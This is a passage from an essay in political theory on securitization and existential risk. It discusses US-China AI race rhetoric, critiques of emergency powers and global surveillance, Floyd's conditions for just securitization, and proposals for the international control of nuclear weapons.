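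Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to humankind, while three described a race with China. He concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the national narrative that Sears had linked to failure, and that the essay could help bring about the race it predicted. Word counts are thin evidence of what an author values, and Futerman accepted that Aschenbrenner might believe an American victory would protect everyone. But he thought the Cold War showed that such beliefs can lead to much the same policies as plain nationalism.

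His better argument is that a comfortable American lead may not leave time to make the technology safe, as Aschenbrenner suggested it would. A government that has spent a fortune because it believes the nation's survival depends on winning will find it hard to slow down once it is ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after it was clear that Germany had none. Futerman and Corin Katzke later developed the case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). It warns of two dangers that do not depend on any theory of securitization: a state falling behind might feel justified in attacking, and spies could steal the leader's models.

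Futerman wrote that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is dangerous by definition. One reader objected that he was trying to prove a fact about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that the wording was poor. He said that failure already includes not dealing with the threat, so the question is whether the national narrative causes it. He also called Sears's definition "slippery" and could imagine macrosecuritization failing while governments still took effective action.

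The same problem could affect Sears's cases. A researcher who knows that a negotiation collapsed may conclude that the national narrative was dominant, and the theory would then fit every case. To test it, researchers would have to judge from speeches and cabinet papers which narrative was dominant before the outcome was known. Even then, the narrative and the outcome could have a common cause, because leaders who already expect a rival to cheat will talk about the nation and also refuse to sign.

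### How the United States and China describe AI now

American rhetoric about national competition has grown much stronger since Sears wrote. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both and argue that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the technology. Their analysis of how a race could lead to war does not cite Sears, but it bears on each of his conditions.

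AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead and fear that the balance of power is about to shift. Influential companies have an interest in the national narrative. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that doubts its rival can build superintelligence is less likely to start a war to prevent it. But this doubt also makes the government less likely to guard against losing control of its own systems.

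In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In November 2023 China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement from an AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. One source of risk they named was problems of control, in which a system does not act as people intend.

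The declaration is closer to humanity securitization than talk of a race is, because it treats the technology itself as a danger to everyone. But it is not binding and does not mention human extinction. China also has a long record of taking part in global debates about nuclear weapons and climate change as matters of humanity's security, which Vuori has studied. A state can use such language for its own purposes. Even if Chinese leaders mean it, Sears's theory would predict failure as long as Washington sees China as the main threat, because consensus requires both countries.

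Agreement might be difficult even without rivalry. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official American, Chinese and European texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. They do not cite Sears in their argument. They measured which words appear near "safety", with a score of 0 for a chance association and 1 for words that always occur together. The closest word was "health" in European texts (0.52), "robustness" in American texts (0.38) and "stability" in Chinese texts (0.24). They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things: in Europe, a product that needs certification; in the United States, a system that needs to work reliably; and in China, a service that must not disturb social order.

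The American figure is fragile because it seems to come from one sentence. Guo and Zhang counted words within a 15-word window that slides along the text. If the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. The European link to health rests on about 65 uses of the word and the Chinese link to stability on about nine. Even so, human survival is not among the 20 closest associations in any of the three sets of texts. If Guo and Zhang are broadly right, Washington and Beijing could both promise to make AI safe, with Washington meaning reliable software and Beijing meaning social order.

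## Objections to treating existential risk as a security emergency, and the replies

Sears wanted to know why calls to protect humanity so often fail, but some of his readers worried more about what would happen if one succeeded. This concern was part of the debate at the Cambridge centre in May 2020. Belfield, who took part, writes in *Nathan Sears* that moving an issue out of normal politics may be necessary to make governments act and cooperate, but could also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

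Hobson and Corry published a detailed critique in September 2023, six months after Sears died. It appeared with other memorial articles, including one by Steven Bernstein on the "antinomies", or contradictions, of securitization. Hobson and Corry doubt that security is as attainable, or as desirable, as Sears thought. Since he could not answer them, any reply has to come from his earlier remarks or from other writers.

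### Who declares the emergency

Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could weaken normal politics within and between countries. They draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules stop applying. In an emergency declared for humanity, the sovereign would decide what "humanity" means and how to protect it. A prime minister who abuses emergency powers may face courts, voters and foreign critics, but a world authority would have fewer people outside it who could object.

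Climate policy offers some evidence. *Climate emergency and securitization politics* (Albert, 2022) reports that 2,252 jurisdictions in 39 countries, including 18 national governments, had declared a climate emergency by August 2022. Most of these declarations led at best to gradual measures, and no state had suspended democratic procedures to cut emissions faster. This is only mildly reassuring, because declarations that changed so little don't show what governments would do if they acted on an emergency.

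Albert thinks a real emergency could make politics more democratic. He borrows the idea of a "politics of the extraordinary" from the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas, who used it to describe periods when organized citizens break with routine and remake basic institutions. The protest movement Extinction Rebellion, for example, demanded zero emissions within a decade and citizens' assemblies to decide how to get there. Albert admits this would take severe climate disasters, an energy crisis and movements strong enough to organize mass general strikes, and calls it an unlikely best case. Even then, a government that needed decades of rapid emissions cuts might weaken elections or courts to stop its opponents from reversing them.

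His argument is harder to apply to engineered viruses. Citizens can study climate data and argue about it in public, but publishing the details of a dangerous virus may help someone make it. People would have to trust the officials who knew those details, which is what Hobson and Corry worry about.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga defends emergency powers more directly. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021), he argues that a government's legitimacy depends partly on keeping people safe, which can conflict with democracy and rights in an emergency. *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) is his reply to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who reject authoritarian powers as a response to climate change. In it he favours activism and citizens' climate assemblies, though he accepts that this course may also need some more authoritarian elements.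 He gives a reason for extraordinary measures, but people who fear such measures also want to know what would limit them.

In *Symposium introduction*, the security scholar Rita Floyd summarizes her theory of just securitization, which is modelled on just war theory and limits emergency responses. She sets five conditions for starting such a response and three for carrying it out. The last column of the table applies them to the compulsory inspection of every laboratory that could make a virus capable of killing everyone.

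| Condition | What Floyd requires | Laboratory inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A real danger to survival, with a high enough probability | Good evidence that someone could make such a virus |
| Just referent | Something that meets or serves basic human needs | Human beings qualify in their own right |
| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting it | No inspections meant to cripple a rival's industry |
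| Proportionality at the start | More expected good than harm | Lives protected outweigh delays to useful medicines |
| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful options | Ordinary safety rules would work less well |
| Proportionality in conduct | Measures that address only this danger | Inspectors do not collect unrelated secrets |
| Necessity | Effective measures that do the least harm | No closures where better locks would do |
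| Discrimination | Respect for certain human rights | No detention of scientists without trial |

Floyd also requires officials to end the emergency once the danger is gone, preferably with a public announcement, and to address what might provoke another one. Meeting her conditions permits officials to act but does not oblige them to. In *When is securitization morally required*, a chapter of her 2024 book, a duty arises only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. This rule is awkward for extinction, since nobody would survive the final failure to try something else. But officials may act before the alternatives fail if the evidence suggests that emergency measures are the best option.

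The criminologist Ian Loader, responding to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would use such a list, because they often deny securitizing anything and because emergencies are exciting and anxious times. Floyd leaves out just war theory's requirement of legitimate authority because groups other than states can securitize. She thinks her conditions on intention and on what deserves protection already guard against self-serving emergencies, but they are a weak safeguard if the people who declare the emergency also judge their own sincerity.

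Proportionality is also a weak limit when the stakes are this high. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8 million lives on average. If we also count future generations, and they number a thousand times today's population, the figure rises to 8 billion. Almost any harm to living people would then look proportionate, and the limits on emergency measures would have to come mostly from Floyd's condition on human rights.

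Ending the emergency may be even harder, because people will not forget how to build a bomb or alter a virus. We do not know how Sears would have limited or ended the exceptional measures he proposed. The first objection does not rule out every emergency measure, and inspecting laboratories might well pass Floyd's test. But it does show that existential security needs rules about who may act and for how long, and that naming humankind as the thing to protect does not provide those rules.

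### Whose humanity

A policy made for "humanity" also depends on who gets to speak for it. Hobson and Corry point out that people have often excluded others from humanity by classing them with nature as "savages". Liberal states have justified wars and interventions as protecting human life. Speaking of one endangered species can also hide that some people create much more of the danger and others are much more exposed to it. Hobson and Corry cite a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp on this inequality.

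Sears had conceded much of this three years earlier. In September 2020 he shared with Belfield an article by Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury about white visions of the apocalypse. It made him notice that "mostly white Anglo men like myself" filled his own bibliographies. He also thought the field's attention to the far future could lead it to overlook indigenous societies that have had to survive the threat of genocide. "My own work is guilty of papering-over difference", he told Belfield. Different communities might fear different threats and want different responses, so he called for "a truly global discussion".

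That discussion is hard to find in his later theory. His 2021 paper on great powers did address unequal responsibility, but his dissertation then made success depend on agreement among the great powers. People on a low-lying island may see rising seas as the main threat to their survival, yet they would have little influence over how the threat is defined or what is done about it.

Rhys Lewis-Jones, who has developed Sears's framework further than most, has a nuclear plan that raises the same problem. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, he suggests that the UN Security Council could take control of the world's thermonuclear weapons. He admits that this would at first look like a "hegemonic global power with a monopoly of nuclear force". The Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so other countries would have little protection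 if those five misused the arsenal.

In his 2025 article, Lewis-Jones writes that existential security dismisses the value of futures in which "advanced civilisation" has collapsed. That dismissal goes beyond Sears's definition, which treats collapse as a danger but does not say that the survivors' lives would be worthless. It is also the kind of judgement Hobson and Corry fear. Many indigenous peoples have lived through the destruction of their own societies, and their descendants could reasonably object to a policy that treated the lives of everyone after a collapse as worthless.

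People can share an interest in preventing extinction without having equal power or the same way of life, but prevention will usually burden some of them more than others. Albert describes "green sacrifice zones", places that bear the damage from clean energy, and cites a projected fortyfold increase in lithium mining. A ban on risky virus research might likewise protect everyone while depriving some poor countries of a vaccine.

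The objection is therefore strong against letting a few governments choose the dangers and the remedies in everyone's name, but much weaker against the claim that everyone has a stake in avoiding extinction. The same claim about the collapse of civilization, which Sears also included, is more contentious because people disagree about which institutions have to survive.

### Threats, risks and where protection stops

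In 2012 Corry distinguished threats from risks. A threat leads directly to harm, like an army about to cross a border. A risk is a condition that makes future harm possible, such as widespread knowledge of how to alter a virus. He and Hobson think Sears and most of the field blur the two. The difference affects when protection can stop, because a government can defeat an army or make peace with it but can never remove every condition that might allow a catastrophe.

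Their main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Those drawn so far have been mostly good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. He argued that people could survive this only with effective global governance and a police force able to stop almost any individual before they acted. In one system he sketched, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones.

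Hobson and Corry describe the result as "pervasive planetary surveillance". They also draw on Cremer and Kemp, who criticized Bostrom for conflating risk with security. On this view, he demands urgent and exceptional measures against the mere possibility of a threat.

This is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, who was asking what the world would need if his hypothesis were true and acknowledged that such surveillance could help a tyrant. But that condition is a weak limit on surveillance, because nobody can prove that the urn contains no black ball. There will always be an argument for watching people more closely.

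Sears used the word "threat" for accidents and climate change as well as weapons, so his category includes many things Corry would call risks. He knew Bostrom's paper, but no reply from him to this objection is known.

Floyd's first condition would rule out universal surveillance based only on the urn. Thousands of nuclear warheads are a real danger with a probability worth taking seriously, but an unknown future invention is not yet a danger of that kind. However, the condition could be met too late, since the evidence for a new virus might become convincing only after someone had released it. "High enough" is also hard to apply when the estimates are largely guesswork.

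Lewis-Jones considers whether protecting humanity from nuclear war is really risk management. He thinks drastic action might be morally required even so, given the harm that would follow if deterrence failed. This argument is plausible for nuclear weapons, which already exist and could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours of an order, but less convincing for technologies whose effects nobody yet understands.

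Managing risks can also be milder than fighting threats. Some of the research Albert reviews found that governments that treated climate change as a security issue mainly adopted tools such as scenario planning and early warning. Hobson and Corry accept that bringing risks into security policy could improve preparation for distant dangers, but they worry that it could also spread emergency measures much further than anyone intended.

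The strength of the objection depends on how many people officials would have to watch. Only a few dozen laboratories work at the highest level of containment, and inspectors could visit them all without disturbing most people's lives. If anyone could do the same work cheaply at home, equal protection would require watching everybody. The objection is therefore weak while few people have a dangerous capability. It grows stronger as the capability spreads, but so does Bostrom's argument for surveillance. Hobson and Corry do not prove him wrong about the danger, but they give good reasons to limit access to the most dangerous tools early, before surveillance that most people would refuse becomes the only effective protection.

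### Whether security can leave the state behind

Sears's most direct answer to the fourth objection is his 2020 claim that the logic of security does not change with its content. Hobson and Corry doubt this claim on historical grounds. Wæver built securitization theory as a simplified model of how people used the idea of security in the 1990s. That usage had grown out of the Cold War and the national security institutions that replaced ministries of war from around 1940, especially in the United States. Appeals to necessity, exceptional powers and a division into "us" and "them" were part of that history. Applying them to the whole planet could mean extending national security practices across it and, in the worst case, assuming a world state without arguing for one.

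Sears was right that the definition carries over, because a species can need protection from extinction just as a state can need protection from conquest. But Hobson and Corry are asking how ministries and armies will behave in practice, which a definition cannot settle. Sears partly agreed, since he warned that applying the national security frame could make existential threats worse. He hoped to avoid this by changing what security policy protects, but he kept the exceptional measures, which are among the habits that Hobson and Corry trace to the state.

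Sears later found that national narratives often defeat appeals to humanity, which seems at first to prove the critics right. If the language of security developed around states, it is not surprising that officials keep presenting a danger to everyone as a danger from a rival.

But four of his ten cases were successes, which counts against the strong version of the objection, that security can never work on behalf of humanity. Hobson and Corry could reply that the successes were ordinary diplomacy. The agreement to protect the ozone layer, for example, regulated a few industrial chemicals and looks more like environmental policy than an emergency measure. They would then need to show the same for the other successes, and Sears's supporters would need to show that the appeal to humanity changed what governments did. Sears also attributed the failures to conditions that can change, such as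 the stability of the balance of power. His finding therefore supports the claim that states usually pull such appeals back towards national security, but not that they always will.

Corry's later work raises a difficulty that Sears's two narratives do not quite capture. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, identify a form of climate politics in which people treat climate policy, rather than climate change, as the existential threat. They want to protect a way of life that depends on fossil fuels, and they use the danger to it to justify extraordinary measures of their own. Securitizing a danger to humanity can give opponents a reason to securitize the remedy. This can happen within one country, without a rival great power.

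Lewis-Jones partly accepts the fourth objection, holding that existential security must also serve national interests. This is realistic, but it means that appeals to humanity still have to go through the institutions that Sears hoped to move beyond.

### Nuclear disarmament and the order of steps

Nuclear weapons show why the choice between securitization and desecuritization matters. Many supporters of disarmament want governments to value the weapons less and see them as less legitimate. Lewis-Jones classifies this as desecuritizing deterrence, which resembles Wæver's preference for returning issues to normal politics. Lewis-Jones thinks this approach is too slow. A government might value its weapons less but still keep them for an extreme crisis, then rely on them again when relations worsen.

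He also thinks deterrence is unusually hard to desecuritize because it no longer depends on speeches. Military plans, budgets and alliances keep it going, so a leader has no particular declaration to take back. He would prefer to securitize humanity, with nuclear war as the threat and a new system of international control as the extraordinary measure. He accepts that the dangers of securitization grow with its scale and that this plan has little chance at present.

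His own evidence suggests that relations between rivals may have to improve first. He argues that NATO and Russia have increasingly treated each other as existential threats, particularly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that states will not move away from deterrence while this continues. He leaves open whether governments must desecuritize deterrence before they can secure humanity. The arms reductions of the late 1980s suggest that the two approaches can work together, because calmer relations and fear of nuclear winter probably both contributed to them.

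Appeals to human survival have succeeded less often when rivals still distrust each other. Lewis-Jones compares his own proposal to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed because of such distrust. The permanent members of the Security Council would face the same dispute today over who should move first, and any one of them could veto the result.
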